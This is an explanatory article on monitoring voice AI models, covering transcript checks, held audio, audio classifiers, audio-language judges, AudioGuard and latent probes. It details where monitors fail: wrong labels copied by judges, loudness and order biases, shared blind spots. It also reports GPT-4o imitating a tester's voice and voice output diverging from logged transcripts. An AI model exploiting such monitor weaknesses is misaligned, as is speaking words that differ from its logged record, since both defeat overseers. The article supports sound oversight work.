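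- The model speaks 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second, and produces its speech no faster than that.
- The text of a word arrives 0.6 seconds after its sound.
- A check takes 0.5 seconds.
- Stopping the player takes 0.1 seconds.

Suppose a health assistant says, "You can safely double the dose if the pain gets worse tonight." The sentence has 12 words and takes 4.8 seconds. The danger is clear at the sixth word, "dose". If the application plays the audio at once and checks every new fragment, the number of further words that escape is:

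speech rate × (transcript delay + check time + stop time) = 2.5 × (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 3

The listener therefore hears "You can safely double the dose if the pain", which includes all of the bad advice. If the monitor waits for a full sentence before checking, the listener hears all 12 words of the sentence and the first three of the next.

If the application holds the whole sentence, it waits 4.8 seconds for the model to finish producing it, 0.6 for the last of the text and 0.5 for the check, which delays the start of the reply by 5.9 seconds. Holding shorter pieces reduces the wait. With four-word pieces, "You can safely double" passes the check after 2.7 seconds, and the next piece, which contains "the dose", fails.

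| Method | Words the listener hears | Added wait before speech |
|---|---|---|
| Check each fragment in parallel | 9 | None |
| Check each sentence in parallel | 15 | None |
| Hold four-word pieces | 4 | 2.7 seconds |
| Hold each sentence | 0 | 5.9 seconds |

A wait of almost six seconds would be very noticeable, since the usual gap between speakers is a quarter of a second. Listeners would not wait that long before every sentence, because the model produces the next sentence while the first is playing. But if the next sentence is longer, there is a gap between them. For example, a second sentence lasting 7.2 seconds would leave 2.4 seconds of silence after the first.

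Delaying playback slightly also helps parallel checks. If playback runs one second behind the model, the application can discard that second of audio when a check triggers. In the example, the listener would then hear about half a word after "dose" instead of three words, but would still have heard the advice to double the dose.

Holding audio takes a fair amount of work. GPT-Live doesn't mark where a stretch of its speech ends, so the developer has to add software that detects pauses and then match each stretch of audio to its text. A pause may come in the middle of an answer, so if the policy requires a warning with every mention of a dose, the developer has to decide when an answer is complete enough to judge. When the user interrupts, the application must clear the held audio and ignore any approval that arrives later.

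OpenAI also says that discarded speech stays in the voice model's context, so the model may later refer to something the user never heard. Long holds could also cause problems, because the model listens continuously and may treat a waiting user's silence as a failure to answer.

Besides allowing faster intervention, holding audio under OpenAI's procedure prevents it from playing if its transcript is missing, whereas a parallel monitor lets such audio through. Holding would have stopped the extra speech in the gpt-realtime-2 case if that speech had been in a separate stretch of audio, but perhaps not if the same stretch also contained the logged words.

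False alarms affect both methods. Suppose the check wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 100, and the assistant speaks 60 sentences in a call. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful interruption is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. An application that cuts off the voice therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate than one that only flags calls for later review. Developers can measure the rate by using a GPT-Live feature to start several sessions from the same stored conversation, then playing each session the same next remark.

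### What was played, and in which words

Timestamps on transcript fragments place the text on the session's timeline, but they don't show when or whether the user's device played the words. According to OpenAI, the player may still have a second of speech left to play when the server has finished.

Suppose the transcript places "but never with alcohol" between 41 and 42 seconds, and the player is running one second behind. The user interrupts at 41.5 seconds, so the application clears the queue. The device has played the audio only up to 40.5 seconds, so the user didn't hear the warning, even though it is in the log. OpenAI's moderation can have a similar effect, since it sometimes cuts off the assistant's current speech without ending the session. Only the player's records can show how much of the audio was played.

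Required disclosures must be worded correctly and played in full. OpenAI's example is "This call may be recorded for quality and training purposes." An application can instruct the model to say this exactly, but the acknowledgment shows only that the service accepted the instruction, and the model may still reword the sentence. The transcript could also show the right wording when the voice said something else, as in the reports of "banana" for "apple" and of a price ten times too high. OpenAI therefore tells developers to check the audio before they mark a disclosure as delivered.

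If the wording has to be exact, OpenAI recommends playing a previously verified recording and controlling the model's output while the recording plays. For a fixed legal sentence, this seems clearly better than checking the model's attempt on every call.

### Transcripts in OpenAI's safety testing

OpenAI has also used transcripts to moderate and test its voice products. For GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, it ran a text moderation model over transcripts of what the user and the assistant said, alongside a classifier that checked the assistant's voice. To test safety, OpenAI turned written test prompts into speech and scored the text of the answers. This let it reuse its text evaluations, but the scores could not reflect tone or sound effects.

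OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) describes more active protection in ChatGPT. The system checks what the user and the model say during the conversation. If it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card whether these checks use transcripts, sound or both.

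The evaluations compared GPT-Live-1 with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode, its predecessor in ChatGPT. One set of prompts came from users who had agreed to share their audio. For these, OpenAI transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated it. OpenAI wrote the other set from its safety policies and converted it to speech. Higher scores are better:

| Category | Advanced Voice Mode, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
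|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 did much better on illicit behaviour and on nearly all the synthetic prompts. On real prompts, it scored lower for emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI considers the real and synthetic prompts complementary, because real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and users sometimes keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer.

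OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so the scores don't estimate how often the model is safe in normal use. It built the real-prompt set around cases where the older models had not given ideal responses. This probably also favours the new model in the comparison, because a model with different weaknesses would tend to do better on prompts chosen for the older models' failures.

The method leaves a larger gap for someone overseeing speech. The card doesn't make clear whether the model received the real users' audio or only a transcript of it, or whether the graders judged text or sound. It also gives no figure for how closely GPT-Live-1's speech matches its text. As with Mimo-Audio-Instruct, a high safety score on text would be reassuring only alongside a measurement of that match.

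OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to elicit harmful behaviour with the live checks turned off. They tested impersonation and altered audio, among other things. Their early findings led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed the fixes were robust, but the card gives no success rates for these attempts.

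The July results are for a model that OpenAI has since replaced for many users. According to 凤凰网科技's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-Live-1.1 has powered voice for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October and became available to developers in November. OpenAI describes it as more reliable with letters and numbers. It has its own system card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, and anyone overseeing this version should use that card's results instead of July's.

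### Sending consequential actions through a text model

A developer can also limit what the voice model can do. GPT-Live passes reasoning and tool use to a text model, a process OpenAI calls delegation. OpenAI introduced delegation so that the voice model could keep talking while a more capable model worked, but it also helps with oversight. The voice model manages the conversation, the text model chooses which tools to use, and the developer's application checks permissions before it runs its own functions.

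If a caller books an appointment, the text model might request the function "book_appointment" with Thursday at 2 pm as the slot. The application can check that slot against the one the caller confirmed, refuse the request or ask a person to approve it. The log contains the function's name, its arguments and the result. If the captions have the wrong day, the log still shows which slot the application booked.

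Confirming that the caller asked for that slot is harder. In one mode, OpenAI's service runs the text model and supplies the conversation context. OpenAI notes that the summary events it forwards to the developer leave out the input, so they show what the text model did but not exactly what it received. In the other mode, the developer runs the text model and writes the request. The developer then has a complete record of the request, but still has to write it from transcripts. If a transcript has the wrong day and the booking repeats it, a check that compares the two would approve the booking.

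Typed or on-screen input avoids this problem. OpenAI suggests sending typed values such as order numbers straight to the text model, so that it has the exact characters. For an expensive or irreversible action, an application could display the details with a button for the user to tap to confirm. The record would then include what the user saw and approved, and would not depend on speech being heard correctly.

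The record doesn't show what the user was told. When the text model reports "Thursday at 2:00 PM", GPT-Live rephrases the result and may say "Tuesday" or get cut off before the time. It can also keep speaking while the application reviews a result, so a user might hear that a booking succeeded before anyone has approved it. OpenAI advises testing the completed action and the played audio separately.

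Delegation also doesn't cover ordinary talk. The voice model determines when to delegate, and if it answers a question about a medicine directly, no tool call appears in the log. That is acceptable for an assistant whose main risk is a wrong booking, but if the main risk is bad advice, most of the harm could happen in speech that the text model never handled.

### Keeping the cascade

In a cascade, advice can be checked as well as actions, because every reply exists as text before the synthesiser speaks it. OpenAI acknowledges that such a system can validate a complete reply before speaking it, whereas GPT-Live needs checks in the playback path to do the same.

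The cascade also allows much faster approval. If its text model writes 40 words a second, the 12-word sentence about the dose would be ready in 0.3 seconds, and the same 0.5-second check would finish at 0.8 seconds. With GPT-Live, under the earlier assumptions, approval took 5.9 seconds, mostly because the application had to wait for the model to speak the sentence. Voice models that generate audio faster than they play it would fall between the two. The cascade would still need time to recognise the user's speech and synthesise its own, but it could check every sentence and probably start speaking several seconds sooner than GPT-Live with held audio.

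A cascade adds delay, loses tone, and leaves developers to coordinate its parts when someone interrupts. According to OpenAI, a customer that handles patient appointments said GPT-Live-1 simplified its code base by 80% compared with its cascade and removed 23,000 lines. Another customer, the language-tutoring company Speak, found that the model interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than OpenAI's earlier audio-native model on a test of full-duplex conversation, but this result does not compare it with a cascade.

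These figures come from customers the seller chose to quote, and they don't include the cost of strict oversight. A developer who has to approve all speech before playback would need to write the pause detection, matching and recovery code, which would reduce the saving. The $0.05 a minute listed on OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* page covers only the voice. The text model, its tools and the small model that runs the checks cost extra. Holding audio also lengthens the call, but six extra seconds add only half a cent.

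For bookings and order updates, an audio-native model with delegation and firm blocks on actions seems reasonable, because the serious mistakes pass through code that can stop them. If a single spoken sentence could injure someone, the cascade's delay and extra code are probably worth accepting.

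## Monitors that listen to the sound

A transcript can have every word right and still leave out much of what a listener would notice. It doesn't show whose voice it is, the tone, or which words the speaker stresses. Laughter, crying and a slammed door are missing unless someone adds a note. Plain text also doesn't show how long a pause lasted or where two people talked at once.

In an example from Li and colleagues' TELEVAL benchmark, a user tells an assistant, "You really thought of everything." In a happy voice this is a compliment, and the assistant can say thank you. In an angry voice it is a sarcastic complaint, and the assistant should ask what went wrong. A reviewer who reads only the text log can't tell whether a thank-you was the right reply. If the assistant said the same sentence, the log wouldn't show whether it was praising or mocking the user.

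In another of their examples, the caller has forgotten their keys and can't get into the house. An adult might want a locksmith, while a child should phone a parent and stay nearby. The right answer depends on the caller's age, which only the voice suggests.

### Reading an answer and listening to it

People can judge an answer differently when they hear it rather than read it, even if the voice is neutral. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 exchanges between people and chatbots, each with two alternative answers, and used a speech synthesiser to read the answers aloud. Of the 94 participants, 48 read the answers and 46 listened to them. Each participant rated the answers in 20 exchanges on a scale from 1 to 100, so every answer received about nine ratings in each form.

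The researchers averaged the ratings and found that readers and listeners preferred the same answer in 53 of the 100 exchanges, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

Part of this disagreement is noise, because individuals' ratings varied a lot. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, where 1 would mean that a new group of raters would give the same averages. If reading and listening led to identical underlying preferences, and ratings followed a normal distribution, the two groups would still agree only this often:

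- correlation between the groups' averages = √(0.81 × 0.74) ≈ 0.77
- share of exchanges with the same winner = 1/2 + arcsin(0.77)/π ≈ 78%

The true ceiling is probably lower, because the reliabilities are for ratings of single answers and the winner depends on the difference between two. Noise could therefore explain half or more of the 47 disagreements. The rest seem to come from the difference between reading and listening. Its effect varied between exchanges, and the groups agreed more often when their preferences were strong. When an exchange made sense only with the previous turn, the winner changed 68% of the time, compared with 35% for self-contained exchanges. Extra length also raised readers' ratings about 40% more than listeners'.

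Broukhim and colleagues removed offensive and distressing material, and all participants were in the United States, so the 53% doesn't apply directly to safety reviews. But a company that grades its voice assistant from transcripts shouldn't assume listeners would give the same grades.

There is more direct evidence that sound helps detect hostile speech. *ToxicTone* (2025), which presents a dataset of toxic speech in Mandarin, reports that detectors using acoustic and emotional features as well as words clearly outperformed text-only ones. *Beyond Content* (2026) warns that detectors relying on text may miss threatening or abusive intonation when the words are harmless.

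### A classifier for one property of the sound

The simplest monitor of this kind checks for one thing, such as an unfamiliar voice. OpenAI built one in 2024 because, during testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to imitate the voice of the person it was talking to. In one published example, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. A transcript would show the outburst but not the change of voice.

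OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes two defences. OpenAI trained the model on examples in approved voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also ran a separate classifier on the audio as the model generated it. If the voice didn't match the approved one, the system blocked the output and ended the conversation.

The card gives the classifier's precision and recall:

- precision = correct alarms / all alarms: 0.96 in English, 0.95 in other languages
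- recall = correct alarms / all real deviations: 1.0 in both

The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal test, and about one alarm in 25 was false. The test included the model's other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from its prompt, and a range of human voices.

A classifier's precision depends on how common the fault is, so it can be much lower in use than in a test. Suppose half of the test conversations contained a deviation from the model's voice. A precision of 0.96 would then mean that the classifier flagged about 4% of normal conversations. If only one conversation in 10,000 contained a deviation, the same error rate would produce roughly 400 false alarms for each correct one. An overseer who sees a figure like 0.96 therefore also needs to know how many false alarms the classifier raises per thousand normal conversations.

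A common way to compare voices is with a speaker encoder, a network that turns recordings into vectors, with similar vectors for recordings of the same person. The monitor measures how closely the output's vector aligns in direction with the approved voice's vector, and raises an alarm if the similarity is below a threshold. OpenAI's classifier may work differently. The method can be very accurate on clean recordings. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, gave one such encoder 100 sets of three clips, and it correctly picked which of two clips had the same speaker as the third every time.

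ChatGPT's voice now comes from GPT-Live, so the 2024 figures shouldn't be applied to it. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has added a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, to supported GPT-Live audio. The watermark helps someone confirm later that a recording came from OpenAI, but not that the model used the right voice. In September, OpenAI introduced custom voices for developers. A check like the one from 2024 would now have to account for which voice each developer had chosen.

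Classifiers can also check tone. For TELEVAL, Li and colleagues had people list the emotions that would suit a spoken reply, then ran an emotion classifier on the audio. The reply's score was the highest probability the classifier gave to any suitable emotion. "Neutral" didn't count unless it dominated the list, because otherwise a flat voice could score well almost everywhere.

Emotion is harder to recognise than identity. The classifier that Park and colleagues used identified the correct emotion out of eight in 80% of 240 clips. Actors recorded these clips, and people in ordinary conversation usually express emotions less clearly, so accuracy on real calls may be lower.

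### Asking an audio-language model to judge

An audio-language model takes a recording and a written question as input and answers in text. An overseer can ask it whether the assistant sounded dismissive without first training a classifier for dismissiveness. Results so far are mixed on how far overseers can trust its answers.

**Agreement with people.** *DRAMA-Eval* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare computer-generated scenes with real recordings from sources such as films and podcasts on six criteria, including expressiveness and how naturally the speakers interacted. Its agreement with individual human raters was 65 to 73%, depending on the criterion, and with the most common human answer it was 66 to 82%.

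The scoring gave half credit when one side chose a tie and the other chose a winner. A judge that answered "tie" every time would score at least 50%, so 65% is less impressive than it may look.

People also disagree with each other, which limits how high any judge can score. For each human comparison in *SpeechCritic* (2026), three raters listened to an English sentence and two versions of it in another language, then chose the better version. They split two to one in 42% of the Japanese test comparisons and 53% of the Spanish ones. A judge that always sided with the majority would still disagree with one of the three raters in each split, so its average agreement with individual raters could not exceed 86% for Japanese and 82% for Spanish.

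Judges do better at ranking whole systems than at judging single recordings. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of systems correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking, although the judge favoured longer answers. That bias mostly affected close comparisons and didn't consistently help one system, so it largely averaged out in the ranking, but it can't average out when an overseer is deciding whether one call went wrong.

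**Using the tone.** A judge can receive audio and still rely mostly on the words. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tests for this with 189 items in which a user says the same sentence in two different emotional tones. Each item also has two spoken responses, one suited to each tone.

In the first test, the judge received one version of the sentence and chose between the responses. In the second, it received both versions and matched them to the responses. Guessing would give 50% in either test. The middle and right columns show accuracy when the prompt told the judge to pay attention to emotion and tone:

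| Judge | One recording, plain prompt | One recording, told to use tone | Both recordings, told to use tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2% | 65.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 60.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.0% | 47.1% | 54.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro could usually tell the two tones apart when it had both recordings, but with only one it was not much better than guessing. An overseer normally has only one recording, so the one-recording scores are the relevant ones. Five people took the one-recording test on a sample of items and scored between 62% and 100%.

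Miller and colleagues then looked for the step that failed. They asked the judges to name the emotion in the recording and, separately, to choose the better response when given the emotion in writing. On items where Gemini 3 Pro got both right, it still chose the wrong response from the audio 26% of the time. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion. The pattern of failures was nearly the same when the researchers replaced the synthetic speech with recordings of people.

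A longer test used conversations of about ten turns in which the user became frustrated at one of two points, and the right response depended on which. With one recording, every judge scored between 47% and 55%, while people scored between 88% and 92%. Newer models may do better, but overseers should run a test like this before using one for this purpose.

**Copying a label from the prompt**
Developers sometimes give a judge extra information, such as another program's label for the speaker's emotion. Park and colleagues tested what happens when that label is wrong. There were eight emotions to choose from, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

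| Judge | Correct from the sound alone | Correct with the sound and a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 10% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% |
| Voxtral Small | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 5% |

None of the six judges matched the specialist classifier's 80% from the sound alone. When the prompt included a wrong emotion, most rarely gave the right one, even though they had the recording. The same judges mostly ignored a wrong label for a clip's language, which they could recognise easily. They seem to rely most on a supplied label when their own recognition is weak, which is also when an overseer would be most tempted to supply one.

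**Loudness, wording and order.** Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, changed one feature of a recording at a time and compared the choices of five judges with those of 15 human listeners. The figures show how often each group preferred the first version, with a tie counting as half:

| Comparison | Listeners | Judges, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder, against the original | 61% | 58% |
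| Richer wording, against concise wording with the same meaning | 55% | 71% |
| Happy voice, against neutral | 41% | 53% |
| Sad voice, against neutral | 22% | 40% |

Like the judges, people preferred louder audio, but turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. The judges preferred richer wording much more strongly than people did. Length alone didn't explain this, because adding silence to the concise version or repeating it didn't help it win. A developer who trained a voice model to score well with these judges could end up with a louder, wordier and more cheerful model that is no better.

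The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the result, so reading them is a poor way to find such biases. It works better to set all recordings to the same loudness and to test the judge on pairs that differ only in an irrelevant feature.

The order of the recordings matters as well. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) found an order bias in every judge it tested. The bias was largest in SpeechJudge, a model for rating how natural speech sounds, whose accuracy differed by an average of 29.4 percentage points depending on whether the correct recording came first or second. Someone comparing a new version of a voice model with the old one can run each pair in both orders, as Hu and colleagues did, and count a win only if the judge picks the same recording both times.

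### Can a judge catch faults it might make itself?

Audio-language judges and audio-native models are trained in similar ways, and sometimes belong to the same model family. If the monitored model fails to respond to the distress in a caller's voice, the judge may also miss the distress and approve the reply.

Some evidence supports this concern. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tested speech models on requests where the safe answer depends on who is speaking or who else is present. The models could usually detect a child's voice, slurred speech or a bystander, but often answered as if they hadn't. Miller and colleagues found a similar failure in judges, which sometimes identified the right emotion but didn't use it. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily help. Huo and colleagues compared five judges from two model families, Qwen and Gemini, and all five favoured louder audio and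 richer wording.

Other weaknesses differ between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of judges that read text, found that when judges favoured one model family's answers, it wasn't consistently their own family. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 strongly favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. These results may not carry over to audio, but they suggest that a second judge from another family can catch some of what the first misses.

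An overseer can measure the problem without knowing how the two models are related, by checking the judge's recall, which is the share of the monitored model's real faults that the judge flags. Suppose people listen to 1,000 recordings and find faults in 50. The judge correctly passes 940 of the 950 good recordings but flags only 10 of the 50 bad ones. It is right 95% of the time, but its recall is 20%. Shared weaknesses would show up as low recall on particular kinds of fault, such as missing a speaker's distress. The same judge might still do well on other kinds, such as strange noises or a switch of language halfway through a reply.

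Breaking the judgment into smaller questions can also help. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) compared AI judges' rankings of voice models with human rankings. When the judges received raw audio, their correlation with the human rankings for tone and background sound was as low as 0.10 for GPT-4o Realtime and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4, working from transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]", reached 0.89 for tone and 0.88 for background sound. The comparison isn't exact because the judges were different models, but it suggests that these models reason better about a sound when it is described in words.

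If a classifier writes the notes, it needs its own test, because the results from Park and colleagues suggest that the judge will often repeat the classifier's mistakes about emotion.

### AudioGuard: checking sound and words separately

Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, describe a monitor that divides the work this way. It came out in April and covers both what users say to a system and what the system says back. For each recording, it does the following:

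1. **SoundGuard** analyses the waveform. It scores the recording for about 6,000 public figures' voices, for a child's voice, and for sounds such as gunfire, screams and breaking glass.
2. **ContentGuard** works on the words. Whisper transcribes the speech, and a small language model called TextGuard labels the transcript as safe or as one of 15 kinds of unsafe content, such as fraud or harassment.
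3. A list of rules combines the scores and decides whether to allow the recording, block it or send it to a reviewer.

The two analyses can run at the same time. A rule can require evidence from both. For example, a rule against fake statements by politicians might be:

block if *public figure's voice* ≥ 0.5 and *misinformation* ≥ 0.5

A recording with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 would pass, because an ordinary remark in a famous voice doesn't break this rule, but a recording with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 would be blocked. A reviewer can see which score triggered a block, and a developer can change the rules without retraining either part.

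Kang and colleagues built SoundGuard from an existing speaker encoder, which they left mostly unchanged, and trained a small network on top of it to produce the scores. TextGuard is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma. Because it would receive transcripts containing a speech recogniser's mistakes, the researchers converted some of its training text to speech and back to text to introduce realistic errors. This raised its accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% on one set of spoken tests and from 93.2% to 95.9% on another.

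**Results.** The researchers compared AudioGuard with five audio-language models prompted to act as safety judges. For recordings with speech, an answer counted as correct only if both the voice and content labels were right. For other sounds, only the sound label counted. The first three columns show scores on parts of the researchers' own benchmark, and the average also includes four outside test sets.

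| System | Speech | Other sounds | ElevenLabs voices | Average of seven sets | Time per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 1.4 s |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 74.0% | 3.2 s |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 72.0% | 40.0% | 67.2% | 2.5 s |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5% | 60.7% | 36.2% | 57.5% | 1.8 s |
| Gemma 3n | 19.4% | 37.9% | 42.7% | 52.4% | 0.8 s |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.5% | 59.7% | 10.3% | 49.9% | 1.0 s |

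The large gap on speech comes mostly from recognising voices. Gemini 3 judged the content correctly in 93.4% of those recordings, almost the same as TextGuard's 93.6%. But each rival was also prompted to name any celebrity from the voice alone, which SoundGuard was specifically trained to do. Some rivals may have been trained not to. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, and it correctly refused 98% of the time in OpenAI's test. If GPT-Audio behaves similarly, the benchmark counted its refusals as errors.

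AudioGuard beat the best rival by only 1 to 6 points on the four outside test sets. Those results are probably a better guide to its advantage in a product where celebrity voices aren't the main concern.

Some of the published figures also conflict. On the ElevenLabs set, made up of voices from that company's generator, AudioGuard reportedly got both labels right 89.0% of the time, while SoundGuard got the voice label right only 79.0% of the time. The first number can't be higher than the second if both were scored the same way. It would be unwise to rely on the exact percentages until the researchers explain the difference.

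The times aren't directly comparable either. The researchers ran AudioGuard on a graphics card in their own lab but reached Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, so the times for those two models include network delays. During a live call, a voice model can say three or four words in 1.4 seconds, unless the application holds the audio back.

The benchmark doesn't show how often a transcript monitor fails in ordinary use, because Kang and colleagues kept only unsafe recordings that a standard transcript check had failed to flag. A developer using the monitor elsewhere would also need to adjust its thresholds. Average accuracy on the researchers' own three sets was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, but fell to 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9. TextGuard was trained in English and was clearly weaker in the other 16 languages tested. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86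 in English, 0.69 in French and 0.56 in Hindi. Good results on ordinary recordings also don't guarantee that a monitor will stop people who try to evade it.

AudioGuard has no label for tone of voice. If an assistant said "You really thought of everything" mockingly, SoundGuard would detect no forbidden voice or alarming noise, TextGuard would find the words harmless, and the recording would pass. A developer could add an emotion classifier's score and a rule that flags praise spoken in an angry or contemptuous voice. If the classifier is wrong about one clip in five, as in the test with actors, the rule would be better for choosing recordings for a person to hear than for cutting off the assistant mid-call.

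## Monitors that read the model's internal activity

AudioGuard and other monitors that analyse audio have to wait until the model has produced some. Before then, the developer can already read the model's latents, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as the model computes its output. A monitor that reads latents doesn't need a speech recogniser, so it avoids both the recogniser's mistakes and the wait for a transcript.

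The time saved can be large. In the earlier example of a health assistant that advises doubling a dose, a monitor reading the transcript let three more words through after the dangerous one. *Local or Escalate?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that scores a speech model's latents in tens of milliseconds. If scoring took 0.05 seconds and stopping the player took 0.1, then at 2.5 words per second about 0.4 words would get through (2.5 × (0.05 + 0.1)). This assumes that the danger is already detectable in the latents when the model produces the word, which a developer would have to show.

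Latents also contain more information than the text stream. At each step, a model like Moshi computes a probability for every possible text token and then draws one. Suppose "fifteen" has a probability of 55% and "fifty" 45%. The text stream will show only the word drawn, not how likely the other was, but both probabilities can be computed from the latents. The latents may also contain information that never becomes text, such as the tone of the user's voice.

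A monitor can't reveal a fault that arises later in the calculation than the point it reads. In Qwen3-Omni, the Thinker writes the reply and the Talker speaks it. A monitor that reads only the Thinker's latents would miss a number that the Talker says incorrectly. An overseer should therefore ask which part of the system a monitor reads, as well as how accurate the monitor is.

### Building a probe

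The simplest such monitor is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from latents. To build one that detects dangerous medical advice, a developer would do the following:

1. Collect conversations and have people label each one as dangerous or harmless.
2. Run the conversations through the model and record the activity *h* of one layer at a chosen moment, such as the start of the reply. *h* is a list of several thousand numbers.
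3. Fit *p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The list *w* has one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. If *w*·*h* + *b* is 2, then *p* is 0.88. Fitting changes only *w* and *b*, so the voice model behaves as before.
4. Set a threshold on conversations that played no part in the fitting. If 10 of 1,000 harmless ones score above it, the false-alarm rate is 1%. If 45 of 50 dangerous ones do, the detection rate is 90%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.
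5. Test the probe, with the same threshold, on voices and languages that were absent from the earlier steps.

The last step matters because a probe will use any difference between the two groups of recordings, including ones the developer didn't intend. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports near-perfect probes for laughter, emotion and accent in a model that generates speech. But all the Welsh recordings came from one speaker and all the New Zealand recordings from another, so the probes for those accents may partly have learned to recognise the two speakers. The neutral recordings also came from a different collection, so the probes could have relied on differences between the collections too.

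Written instructions can have a similar effect. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) leaves them out because a prompt such as "Listen to this audio" can affect the latents at every later position. A deployed assistant always has instructions, so a developer should fit the probe with those instructions in place and retest it when they change.

The probe can produce a new score at every step of a conversation, but one high score may be a fluke. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies linear probes to a text model's replies as it writes them, and smooths the scores so that the monitor reacts only when they stay high over several tokens. In a voice model with steps of 80 milliseconds, averaging over ten steps could delay the alarm by up to 0.8 seconds, or two words of speech. That would use up much of the time saved by not waiting for a transcript.

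### Can a probe trained on text work on speech?

Labelled text is far easier to get than labelled recordings, so a developer would like to train a probe on typed conversations and use it on spoken ones. This works only if the model represents both in much the same way.

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave four open models the same questions as text and as synthetic speech. At each layer, they compared the latents using centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For two sets of latents *X* and *Y*, with their averages subtracted, it is:

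CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. CKA is high when words that are close together in the text latents are also close together in the speech latents, and its maximum is 1.

The models answered less accurately from speech, by very different amounts. SpeechMMLU tests general knowledge, and BBH tests reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy lost on SpeechMMLU | Accuracy lost on BBH | Speech and text similar in middle layers? |
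|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 points | 12.8 points | Clearly |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 7.0 points | 7.7 points | Clearly |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 59 points | about 12 points | Broadly, without matching layer for layer |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 points | 2.2 points | No |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, most of the drop in BBH accuracy from text to speech came from puzzles about working out who is lying. The model solved 90% of them from text and 52% from speech, even though its middle layers had similar latents for both.

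To find where the model's processing of text and speech diverges, Hsu and colleagues measured how much it favoured the right answer over the strongest wrong answer at each layer. They used 233 BBH questions that Qwen2.5-Omni got right only from text and 107 that it got right only from speech. In the last six layers, the margin was 0.14 higher with text input for the first group and 0.23 higher with speech input for the second. So the model can represent a spoken question much like a written one and still give a different answer. This suggests that a probe trained on text is more likely to work on speech if it detects the question's topic from a middle layer than if it predicts the answer from a late one.

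*Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured CKA at the point where speech enters the language model. Four existing models scored between 0.36 and 0.43. The researchers' own model, trained to give speech the same length and representation as its transcript, scored 0.64. A variant scored 0.71 but did worse on a test of spoken reasoning (48.8 against 52.9), which is further evidence that closer alignment doesn't guarantee better answers.

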